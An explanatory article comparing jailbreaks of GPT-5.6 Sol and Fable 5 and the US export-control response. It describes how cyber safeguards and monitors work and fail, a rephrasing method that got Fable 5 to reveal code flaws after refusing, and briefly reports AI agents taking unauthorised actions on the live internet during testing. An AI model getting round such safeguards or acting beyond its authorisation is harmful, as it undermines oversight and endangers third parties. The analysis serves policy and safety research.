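# The GPT-5.6 Sol jailbreaks and the Fable 5 export controls compared

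## Which models, agencies and events are being compared?

In the summer of 2026, researchers found ways around the safeguards on two leading AI models, and the US government responded very differently to each. The first model was Fable 5, from the American company Anthropic. On 12 June, three days after the model launched, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using it after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards that limit its use in hacking. The second model was GPT-5.6 Sol, from Anthropic's competitor OpenAI. When OpenAI released Sol to the public on 9 July, it disclosed that a British government institute had broken the model's cyber safeguards too, but the US government issued no order against OpenAI.

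A day later, the business magazine Fortune compared the two cases. In *U.K. agency finds 'universal jailbreaks' unlock dangerous cyber capabilities...*, Kahn (2026), writing with Emily Forlini, judged that Sol probably had weaknesses similar to the one that led to export controls on Fable 5. If so, the government seems to have punished one company for something it tolerated from the other. Whether the weaknesses were similar depends on what kind of jailbreak each team found and what each model could do once its safeguards failed.

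### Safeguards and jailbreaks

AI companies try to prevent harmful output by training models to refuse some requests, monitoring accounts, banning users, giving vetted users special access, and running classifiers. A classifier is a separate model that reads a conversation, or the main model's internal signals, and flags or blocks harmful content. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the report on capabilities, tests and safeguards published with the model, describes a new classifier that monitors Sol's internal signals while Sol is generating an answer. If those signals look dangerous, the system pauses the text on the user's screen until a further check determines whether it can continue.

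A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give help its safeguards should block. In the simplest form, the user wraps a forbidden request in extra text that tricks the model into answering, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

Jailbreaks differ greatly in how much they unblock. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one kind of request, or a few results, while a universal jailbreak is one method that works across a wide range of blocked requests. Suppose a library runs a chatbot and instructs it never to give away the ending of a detective novel. One reader asks it to correct the spelling in a plot summary, and it adds the murderer's name. This jailbreak is narrow because the trick fails for every other book. Another reader writes a paragraph that, when pasted above any question, makes the chatbot reveal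 the ending of any novel he names and explain the false clues. This jailbreak is universal.

The scope of a "universal" jailbreak varies. OpenAI uses the term for an attack that works on many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each one. CNAS's use of the term can cover jailbreaks that work across unrelated subjects, such as "Do Anything Now", an early ChatGPT prompt that worked for hacking, weapons and sexual content. A jailbreak can also be universal within a single field, for example if it unlocks most kinds of forbidden cyber help but doesn't work for a question about biological viruses. The universal jailbreaks in the British finding about GPT-5.6 were in the cyber domain.

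Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the post that announced the model's return, divides the other end of the scale more finely. A "minor" jailbreak gets past the classifiers but reaches only material that was probably harmless anyway. A "narrow harmful" one extracts a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unblocks a whole class of them. Anthropic rated every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by then as minor, but it was grading its own product at the end of a dispute with the government over how serious those jailbreaks were.

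Developers look for these gaps through red-teaming, in which authorised testers try to break a system's safeguards before someone hostile does. Some red-teamers have grey-box access, which makes their job easier by showing them part of the system's inner workings that ordinary users cannot see. Anthropic calls full robustness against jailbreaks "probably impossible", and OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model. Both companies aim to make jailbreaks slow and expensive to find, and to catch the people who use them.

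### Why cyber skill is dual-use

The safeguards in both cases were meant to prevent help with cyberattacks, which is unusually hard to separate from help with legitimate work. A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is code that uses such a flaw to do something the software's owner does not allow. Suppose a clinic's booking system accepts anything a patient types into the date-of-birth box, so that a carefully malformed entry brings up other patients' records. If a model reads the code and points out the flaw, the clinic's programmer can repair it, but an intruder could use the same answer to break in. An exploit can also be legitimate, because the programmer may run it against a test copy to check her repair.

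The wording of a request often does not reveal whether a defender or an attacker is asking. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) acknowledges that defensive and offensive activity "can initially look similar" and that the safeguards will sometimes interrupt legitimate work. A developer therefore has to draw a line between allowed and blocked tasks somewhere along a continuous range, and the two companies drew it in different places.

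OpenAI lets ordinary users use its models for debugging, security education and human-led searches for vulnerabilities in code. Its policy prohibits making and spreading advanced malware. It also treats some research as too risky for general users, including long-running agentic searches for vulnerabilities, in which the model works through many steps with tools, and chained exploits against other people's live systems. OpenAI reasons that current models are better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks, so broad access helps defenders more than attackers for now.

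Anthropic made Fable 5's classifiers much stricter. It says they block plainly dangerous requests, such as one for a chain of exploits; ambiguous ones, such as a request to find security vulnerabilities; and some that are probably benign. Anthropic calls this last group the safety margin and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, accepting that users would find the refusals frustrating.

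The same request to list the flaws in a piece of code could be permitted use of GPT-5.6 Sol but a breach of the safeguards on Fable 5, which complicates any comparison of jailbreaks. Getting past a company's safeguards is therefore weak evidence of how much dangerous help its model gave.

### The models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has more safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to general users and gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Nolan (2026) reported on launch day, in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, that Fable 5 was the first Mythos-tier model the public could use.

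Anthropic rates Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. It says Fable 5 offers the public no such unique offensive ability because its safeguards are strong. The safeguards are therefore all that separates the public from Mythos 5's cyber skills. A jailbreak that removed them completely would be serious, but one that weakened them slightly might give an attacker nothing that weaker models didn't already offer.

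GPT-5.6 is a family of three models. Sol is the flagship, Terra is a cheaper model for everyday work, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI grades its models for dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, and it rated all three "High" for cybersecurity, below the top grade of "Critical". In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI also reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, on ExploitBench, a test of skill at exploiting software flaws, while producing about a third as much text. That puts Sol in roughly the same class as the Mythos line, though the result doesn't show how it compares with Mythos 5.

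OpenAI runs a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, through which security researchers and organisations that verify their identity can get more permissive settings on its models. It did not release a separately named equivalent of Mythos 5. Both companies therefore had a guarded version for the public and a less restricted one for vetted users, and the jailbreaks at issue in both cases were attacks on the public safeguards.

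### The agencies and the law

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. It relies on voluntary access, which the leading AI companies agreed to give at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, as Kahn notes. AISI found the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks and was also among the groups that red-teamed Fable 5 before launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

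Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tests models before release. CAISI is an office of the Commerce Department, which also administers export controls on commercial technology through its Bureau of Industry and Security. The testers and the officials who can restrict a product therefore both answer to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

An export control is a legal restriction on who may receive or use a technology, and it can apply even when nothing crosses a border. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) sets out the rule on "deemed exports", under which releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country.

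The Commerce Department's export-control directive of 12 June covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality at login, so it shut off both models for everyone. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known use of American export-control powers against a particular frontier model.

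On 2 June, ten days before the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed several agencies to design a voluntary framework for testing models with strong cyber abilities. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in the section on the framework authorises a mandatory licensing or permit system for new models. The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the framework, so the deadline had not passed when the Commerce Department acted or when OpenAI launched GPT-5.6.

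OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in that gap. The restriction it faced was a staggered release. At the government's request, OpenAI first opened the model to a small group of partners, whose participation it had disclosed to officials, and only later to everyone. OpenAI accepted this as a short-term step but said such a process should not become the long-term default.

### Timeline

Most of the dates come from the companies' own announcements. Two issues of a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, give matching dates: *AISN #76* for the events of June and Fable 5's return, and *AISN #77* for the GPT-5.6 launch. A Reuters story in the Cyprus Mail fits less well, because it cites an OpenAI post on X from "late on Tuesday", which would be 7 July. The system card is dated Thursday 9 July, and Kahn also puts the public rollout on that day.

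News reports also differ slightly on how long the restrictions on Anthropic lasted. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) rounds down to two weeks, while *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (The Hacker News, 2026) gives about two and a half. The controls were in force for 18 days, and the public regained access to Fable 5 on the nineteenth day. OpenAI's limited preview lasted 13 days and began while the controls on Anthropic were still in force.

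- **2 June 2026:** President Trump signs the executive order on voluntary pre-release testing.
- **9 June:** Anthropic launches Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for selected partners.
- **12 June:** The Commerce Department issues the export-control directive, and Anthropic disables both models for all users.
- **26 June:** OpenAI begins the limited preview of GPT-5.6.
- **30 June:** The Commerce Department lifts the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
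- **1 July:** Fable 5 returns to users worldwide.
- **9 July:** OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 to the public and publishes the system card with AISI's findings.
- **10 July:** Fortune publishes Kahn's comparison of the two cases.
- **11 July:** The Russian technology site 3DNews publishes its own comparison.

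## What did the UK AI Security Institute find in GPT-5.6 Sol?

AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round of its tests on GPT-5.6. Some let the model carry out long agentic tasks, such as searching for vulnerabilities and writing exploits, and AISI's testers often needed only hours to develop one. OpenAI disclosed this in one paragraph of the system card it published on 9 July 2026. OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate a failure of its own safeguards, so the basic result is credible. But the paragraph leaves out much of what an outsider would need to judge how serious the failure was.

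### What OpenAI wanted to prevent

OpenAI designed its cyber safeguards around three possible disasters: an intrusion into industrial control systems, a flaw in widely used software that lets an attack spread by itself, and a multi-billion-dollar intrusion into international banking systems. It believes the groups likely to attempt these, such as mid-tier states and criminal gangs, still lack some of the skill, money or hardware they would need, and that GPT-5.6 does not necessarily supply what they lack. OpenAI also wants to stop people with moderate skill and few resources from using the model to attack large numbers of poorly defended systems.

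AISI found a universal jailbreak, which OpenAI worries about much more than narrow ones. This is because OpenAI estimates that a model gives an attacker meaningful help only over dozens or hundreds of turns. If an attack takes 200 turns, and each turn needs its own narrow jailbreak that takes half an hour to find, the attacker would spend 100 hours getting past the safeguards. A universal jailbreak that took five hours to develop would work on every turn. OpenAI thinks the real gap is wider still, because constant jailbreaking also makes the model worse at the task.

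### How the safeguards work

In its June announcement, OpenAI said that no single safeguard is enough against a determined attacker, so it uses several at once.

The first barrier is the model itself, which OpenAI trained to refuse requests that break its cyber policy. On test prompts drawn from real use, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.981 out of 1, up from 0.928 for the previous model, GPT-5.5. On tests made up of jailbreaks, Sol refused only 59% of requests, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a September post about a later model, so other safeguards had to catch the rest.

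The next barrier is what OpenAI calls an activation classifier. It monitors Sol's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text, and can pause an answer for a further check. Activations form different patterns in each model, so OpenAI trained separate classifiers for Sol and Terra. It did not announce any for Luna.

A two-stage monitor also scans every conversation with all three models. First, a fast classifier flags anything related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, whether or not it looks dangerous. Flagged material then goes to a slower model called the safety reasoner, which compares the answer with OpenAI's list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For example, the classifier should flag both a request for help configuring an office firewall and a request for Sol to search hundreds of programs for flaws and combine them into an attack. The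 safety reasoner should block only the answer to the second request.

OpenAI tested the monitoring system and reported its recall, the share of high-risk examples that the system flags.

| Test examples | Prompts | Model's answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, 26 June | 71.6% | 81.0% | 81.6% |
| Cybersecurity, 9 July | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |
| Biology, both dates | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |

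The system missed about one in five high-risk cyber examples, compared with about one in twenty in biology. OpenAI chose difficult examples, including borderline ones, so the system may miss a smaller share in everyday use. The June figures come from OpenAI's system card for the limited preview. Overall cyber recall barely changed between the two cards, although OpenAI was strengthening its safeguards during those weeks in response to outside testing.

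A monitor that misses one dangerous message in five can still stop a long attack if its misses are random, since five dangerous messages in a row would all get through only once in 3,125 attempts. A universal jailbreak removes much of that protection because a trick that gets one message past the monitor will probably work on the next.

Repeated attempts to chain exploits or to search for vulnerabilities on a large scale can also trigger an automated review of the user's account, and sometimes a human one. OpenAI may then monitor the account more closely, apply stricter blocks, or suspend or ban the user. Companies that build products on GPT-5.6 can attach a user identifier to each request, which lets OpenAI penalise one abuser without cutting off the company's other users.

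Finally, OpenAI gives vetted members of Trusted Access for Cyber more help with work such as analysing malware and checking that a repair has fixed a flaw. It still monitors them and blocks the most dangerous requests.

OpenAI says that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on its earlier models. The increase shows that the safeguards became stricter, but it doesn't measure how much harmful activity still gets through. Some of the blocked activity is legitimate, so ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, let users easily retry a prompt on a less capable model.

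### How AISI tested the safeguards

AISI and OpenAI had worked together before. In September 2025, OpenAI said it was among the first companies to sign a voluntary agreement with AISI. It also said that joint work under its British and American agreements already included red-teaming OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse.

AISI looked for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 and reported them, OpenAI changed the system in response, and AISI tried again. OpenAI says there were "several rounds" but does not give the number, the dates or the total time AISI spent. It also refers only to "the model", without specifying Sol, Terra or Luna, though Kahn's Fortune article treated the finding as one about Sol. Because OpenAI kept changing the safeguards, AISI must have tested more than one version, and the public may have received a version that AISI did not test.

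AISI's testers had extensive grey-box access, which made the safeguards easier to evade. They could read the safety reasoner's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out while judging an answer), they had the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, and they could see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt.

An ordinary user has none of this information, so they would probably need longer than AISI did. How much longer is unclear, because all the outside jailbreak testers that OpenAI describes could see the safety reasoner's chain of thought and the classifier labels. A real attacker might also lose their account while experimenting, and OpenAI does not say whether AISI's testers faced that risk. AISI's testers were also specialists. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended AI systems, but OpenAI does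 not say whether AISI used it on GPT-5.6.

Attackers without AISI's inside information can still outnumber its testers, keep trying for months and share any jailbreak that works. AISI's speed is therefore good evidence that the safeguards had gaps experts could find, but weak evidence of how soon those attackers would find one.

### What the jailbreaks made possible

The universal jailbreaks that AISI found were all in the cyber domain, as far as OpenAI reports. OpenAI does not say whether AISI also looked for jailbreaks in biology or chemistry.

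Some of the cyber jailbreaks kept working throughout long agentic tasks in vulnerability discovery and exploit development. OpenAI tries to block users outside Trusted Access for Cyber from doing such work at scale. An unvetted user with one of these jailbreaks might therefore have received help that OpenAI meant to reserve for vetted researchers.

AISI also tested the jailbroken model on public benchmarks of offensive cyber skill and apparently found no loss of ability. A jailbreak can get a model to answer forbidden questions but make its answers worse, which limits the jailbreak's value to an attacker. OpenAI does not name the benchmarks or give the scores, so it is impossible to tell how large any loss was.

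The result weakens an argument that the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) made in *GPT-5.6* during the limited preview, before OpenAI published AISI's findings. Mowshowitz argued that knowing about a weakness in some code is only one part of an attack, so safeguards that stop users from stringing the parts together remove most of the danger, even if they let individual steps through. Mowshowitz guessed that OpenAI's combination of safeguards was robust enough in practice for the time being. But a jailbreak that supports a long agentic task lets the model string steps together.

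The argument still has some merit because Sol's skill was limited. In OpenAI's capability tests, Sol did not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by itself, so a jailbreak alone would probably not enable one. But OpenAI thinks GPT-5.6 could help attackers find and exploit flaws in poorly defended targets on a large scale.

AISI's finding covers what the safeguards failed to block in a test. OpenAI does not report that anyone used the jailbreaks in a real attack. It also does not say whether the jailbroken model found previously unknown vulnerabilities, or whether its exploits would have worked on software in real use.

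### Other searches for jailbreaks

OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically. The search used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, of computing on a single Nvidia A100 GPU.

OpenAI used CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, to test whether a jailbreak would help a real attacker. With all blocking turned off, Sol completed 83.6% of the tasks without a jailbreak and 83.0% with the best jailbreak from the search, so this jailbreak barely reduced its performance. With the safeguards on, an attacker using the jailbreak could initially complete 10.0% of the tasks, which fell to 0% after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

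The 0% applies only to that one jailbreak. OpenAI had already reported the figure on 26 June in the system card for the limited preview, which did not mention any jailbreak tests by AISI. The July card repeated the figure and added AISI's finding. OpenAI does not say whether AISI's rounds came before or after the improvement, so the finding does not prove that AISI broke the strengthened version. It does show that completely fixing the best attack found by a very large automated search is poor evidence that no other universal jailbreak exists.

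Four private red-teaming organisations, which OpenAI does not name, also tested the safeguards. They started on 3 June and worked for more than a month, using a version of the system that behaved like the public product. Like AISI, they could see the safety reasoner's chain of thought and the classifiers' labels. OpenAI does not say that it gave them the exact policy wording.

These organisations looked mainly for universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity and biology. A jailbreak passed the first check if it produced prohibited output on several different examples. OpenAI then tried it on longer tests, including CyberGym and ExploitBench, because its highest priority was to block jailbreaks that keep working throughout long agentic tasks.

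OpenAI says it dealt with everything these organisations found before the public launch. It doesn't say how many jailbreaks they found or how long each one took. Without those figures, it is hard to tell whether AISI was unusually good at breaking the safeguards or whether other experts with similar access could do it about as quickly.

### Did OpenAI fix the problem?

OpenAI made a more cautious claim about AISI's jailbreaks than about those from the private testers. It said that by launch it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the jailbreaks AISI had reported. This suggests that OpenAI made progress against them, but OpenAI did not say that all of them had stopped working.

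OpenAI also reported that AISI expected further red-teaming to find similar jailbreaks. Both statements can be true, because blocking a known jailbreak doesn't necessarily remove the weakness behind it. Similarly, a spam filter may block one fraudulent email but let through a reworded version.

The test results support AISI's expectation. In every round after the first, AISI tested a system that OpenAI had already tried to improve in response to AISI's reports, and it still found universal jailbreaks. OpenAI reports no final round in which AISI checked the last set of changes, which may have worked better than the earlier ones. The technology site The Decoder reported that AISI had also been unable to verify the final fixes for GPT-5.5, after finding a universal jailbreak for that model in six hours.

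OpenAI released GPT-5.6 anyway because it believed the safeguards as a whole sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. It based this decision partly on a fuller internal report, which it keeps private because some details could help attackers. It also expected broad access to help defenders more than attackers. After launch, it planned to run automated red-teaming continuously, keep a rapid-response team for new jailbreaks, and do more testing with AISI.

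### What has come out since July?

AISI's list of red-team posts, which runs to 23 November 2026, includes no report on GPT-5.6's safeguards, so OpenAI's paragraph remains the main public account of the tests.

OpenAI has not announced a retest by AISI in its later updates to GPT-5.6. On 3 August, it added results to the online system card on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. It did not change the passage about AISI. Three days later, OpenAI released updated versions of Sol and Luna in ChatGPT with the July safeguards, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the August update. The updated Sol scored higher than the July version on cyber prompts drawn from real use (0.999 vs. 0.981) but lower on synthetic ones (0.982 vs. 0.998). Codex users continued to get the July version.

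The closest thing to a retest came with OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra. In September, OpenAI said it was checking that all jailbreaks from its earlier testing periods remained blocked, which should include those AISI found in GPT-5.6 if OpenAI's records are complete. But Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak attempts in OpenAI's tests, compared with 59% for Sol. Even if the AISI jailbreaks fail on Astra, that would not show that the July fixes protected Sol.

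AISI tested Sol again, but for a different purpose. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, compares Sol with two newer models on a simulated company network. AISI turned off the cyber safeguards to measure the models' hacking ability.

In August, AISI reported a security incident separate from the jailbreak finding. During one of its cyber evaluations, AI agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions and Sol took two. Sol's cyber classifiers were off at the time, so the incident is not evidence that anyone had jailbroken the public version.

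## What was the jailbreak found in Fable 5?

Amazon researchers found that Fable 5 would repair flawed code after refusing to review the same code for security problems. The repairs revealed where the flaws were, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic called this routine defensive work that other models could do, and so did the only outside expert known to have read Amazon's paper. The Trump administration saw the jailbreak as a way to access the dangerous abilities of Mythos 5, but no public evidence shows that the researchers accessed them. AISI had separately found a partial jailbreak of Fable 5 before launch, and its results look more serious than Amazon's.

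### How the safeguards worked

Fable 5 screened for dangerous cyber use in two stages, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A probe monitored the model's internal activations in every conversation. If the probe flagged a conversation, a classifier then checked it, and the two results together determined whether it was blocked. Anthropic trained the classifier on examples of forbidden cyber conversations and on attacks generated by automated red-teamers, giving extra weight to long agentic tasks because they make large-scale abuse possible.

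On most interfaces, blocked requests went to Opus 4.8, a weaker Anthropic model that was already public. Anthropic therefore concluded that Fable 5 gave hackers no more help than Opus 4.8 did. Without the safeguards, Fable 5 would have given them much more. Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5, produced a working exploit in 88.4% of attempts on a set of Firefox flaws, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8.

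The safeguards often reacted slowly. In tests on ExploitBench, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but after an average of 27 turns. 10a Labs, one of the outside testers, found that the classifiers recognised the pattern of an attack once enough pieces had appeared. They have much less to recognise in a single request that looks like ordinary programming.

Even so, many security professionals found Fable 5 too strict. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team, complained that it refused even to read a blog post remotely related to hacking. Another researcher, Matt Suiche, said just asking for secure code set off the safeguards. SC Media's *'Mythos-level' Fable model released to public* reported both complaints.

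### What Anthropic claimed

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said that the US government, AISI, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours red-teaming the safeguards. It said none of them had found a universal jailbreak, but it expected that someone eventually would. The goal stated in the system card was for the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

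Anthropic published these results from testers other than AISI:

| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks for single tasks, none universal |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one attack, and about five more seeking a universal jailbreak | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
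| 10a Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | Failed to produce ransomware |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not stated | No tasks completed, but inconsistent blocking of borderline requests |
| Anthropic's automated red-teamer | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per attempt | 5% of tasks completed, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |

These results are good evidence that the safeguards were hard to break, but much of the outside testing used Opus 4.8 in place of Fable 5. Bug bounty participants also could not automate their attacks through Anthropic's API or rewind a conversation after a block.

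The test tasks were mainly offensive, such as exploiting flaws, writing ransomware and taking over a target system. Amazon's researchers instead asked for something a defender would want. ALICE's result had already suggested that the safeguards were less consistent with such borderline requests.

Soon after the launch, a hacker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 and posted screenshots as evidence. The hacker said the model gave useful information on subjects including cybersecurity and explosives. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems. Screenshots alone cannot show whether the answers would have helped an attacker.

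### What the Amazon researchers did

Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, has given the fullest public account of Amazon's paper. She created the Pentagon's first bug bounty and serves on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee. Anthropic showed her the paper privately and asked for her opinion.

In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris explained that the researchers used both open-source software with known flaws listed in a public catalogue and new code in which they had planted flaws. A model might remember a catalogued flaw from its training data, but it has to detect a planted one itself.

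The researchers gave the code to Fable 5, Mythos and Opus. Fable 5 refused to review it for security problems but agreed when they asked only for repairs. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested whether the repairs worked.

Kahn (2026) pointed out in *'Fix this code'* that a repair can help an attacker because the model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. Suppose a model repairs the clinic's booking system by making the date-of-birth box accept only dates. Anyone who compares the old code with the new can see where the weakness was. A script that tests the repair would enter something other than a date in the box, and the same script could expose patients' records at a clinic that hadn't installed the repair.

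On 12 June, Anthropic said a demonstration had involved a "small number" of minor, previously known flaws. Neither Anthropic nor Moussouris has said exactly how many Fable 5 found. In its fuller account on 30 June, the company added that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit the flaw.

It is unclear how much of that exploit the model wrote itself. Moussouris's article mentions only the test scripts and the manual steps needed to make them. But the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* quotes her saying such scripts could become "proof of concept code", which demonstrates that a flaw is exploitable. She and Anthropic may have been describing the same code. If an expert had to assemble that code by hand, the model saved an attacker less work than if it wrote the exploit itself.

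### Was it really a jailbreak?

Moussouris said the method used on Fable 5 wasn't a jailbreak. *'It's not a jailbreak'* (Ma, 2026) quotes a post in which she called it "Defense Oriented Prompting" and said defenders need what it produced. She also told The Atlantic that Fable 5 was "working as intended", in a passage Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog.

Fable 5 refused to look for flaws when the researchers asked directly, then revealed them when they asked differently. That makes the method a jailbreak in the usual sense, even if the information was harmless. Moussouris's argument is better understood as a criticism of the safeguards for blocking the first request. Anthropic accepted that the researchers had bypassed its safeguards, but said the bypass had reached only probably benign requests that it blocks as a safety margin.

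After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a more detailed list of what its classifiers should block. It classed repairing simple or already identified flaws as benign. It classed finding flaws that other models can also find as low-risk, although the classifiers still blocked many such requests. Anthropic wanted to block the high-risk uses, which were developing exploits and finding flaws that other widely available models would miss.

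By that list, most of what Moussouris describes was benign or low-risk. The exploit is harder to classify. Anthropic says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits, but it also said the Amazon case involved only routine defensive work. Anthropic wrote the list after the dispute, so it is weak evidence of where the company drew the line in June.

### Did the method unlock Mythos-level skill?

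The administration thought the danger was specific to Anthropic's new models. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), people familiar with the matter said Amazon's report showed how to reach parts of Mythos that threatened national security.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so in one sense any answer from Fable 5 comes from Mythos, even a poem. The jailbreak's importance depends on whether the researchers got hacking help that they could not have got from a weaker model.

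Anthropic tested this by giving the same flaws to other models. It reported that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify them. Eight models could also reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models.

The result also suggests that blocking this request would have achieved little. Fable 5 would have passed it to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws.

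However, Anthropic's test covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. It doesn't show what the same method would have found in a large, real codebase with subtle, undiscovered flaws. If Fable 5 had found flaws there that other models missed, an attacker could have used it to gain some of Mythos 5's advantage. Researchers could test this by asking Fable 5 to repair such a codebase and comparing its results with those of Opus 4.8 and an unguarded Mythos 5.

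Nobody has published such a test. Amazon's researchers gave their code to Mythos and Opus as well as Fable 5, but Moussouris does not say how the results compared. Kahn noted that the method, as Moussouris described it, did not unlock Mythos's most powerful ability, which is to autonomously find several flaws and chain them into an attack.

The public evidence therefore supports Anthropic's view of what the researchers obtained. The administration may have had reason to worry about what others could obtain with the same method, but it has not published a technical case for that concern. Anthropic said the directive contained no specific details of the national security concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

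Anthropic also says that CAISI, the government's testing office, later examined the original and strengthened safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That judgement covers the safeguards as a whole, so it could be correct even if Amazon had found a real gap.

### Who had read the paper?

Amazon gave its findings to the administration. Anthropic reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the directive and showed it to Moussouris, who wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. The paper was not public during the dispute, and Amazon does not appear to have released it since.

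Moussouris is a well-qualified witness, and she said Anthropic was not paying her. But she received the paper from the company under investigation, and she strongly opposed the export controls. Kahn reported that an unnamed source had told Axios the administration considered her a "radical Democrat". That might explain why officials discounted her view, but it isn't evidence that she misdescribed the paper.

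Some of her conclusions also go beyond the paper. She argued that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. Anthropic later trained a classifier that blocks the method more than 99% of the time, but admitted that it also interrupts harmless coding work more often. She was therefore partly right that a fix would make the model less useful, but wrong if she meant that Anthropic could not block the method at all.

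On Sunday 14 June, a group of security experts led by Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, published an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. The letter had more than 40 signatories by that evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and SC Media later reported over 100. The signatories included Moussouris, the computer scientist Paul Vixie and the chief executive of the security company Sophos.

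The signatories argued that Amazon's method only made Fable 5 review code for security, which they did not consider an offensive ability. They also said that GPT-5.5, Kimi and Anthropic's weaker models could do similar reviews. But Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not yet read the paper. Their letter is useful evidence of what defenders need and what other models can do, but it cannot independently confirm Amazon's findings.

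It is harder to accept the signatories' broader claim that Mythos-class models are "not uniquely good" at finding flaws and turning them into exploits. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5 reached an average of 10.75 of the 16 milestones on the way to a full exploit, while GPT-5.5 reached 4.44. AISI also found Mythos 5 stronger than GPT-5.5 on expert-level cyber tasks. The model had Mythos-level skill, though Amazon's demonstration may not have needed it.

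Amazon has said little about how serious it considered the finding. During the dispute, a spokesperson said the company does not share details of its security discussions with governments. The day before Fable 5 returned, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, published *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, in which its security chief, Amy Herzog, wrote that the most important job of the safeguards was to keep adversaries from using the model for "deep vulnerability research". She did not say whether Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do such research.

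### What AISI found

AISI attacked the launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards with manual and automated methods. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that made the model answer individual questions about offensive cyber topics, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic included AISI's account of these tests in the system card.

After about two more days, the testers had extended the jailbreak to agentic tasks. It sometimes let the model take several malicious steps with tools, but they could not reliably get the model to complete a long task. They were still modifying the attack when Anthropic released the model.

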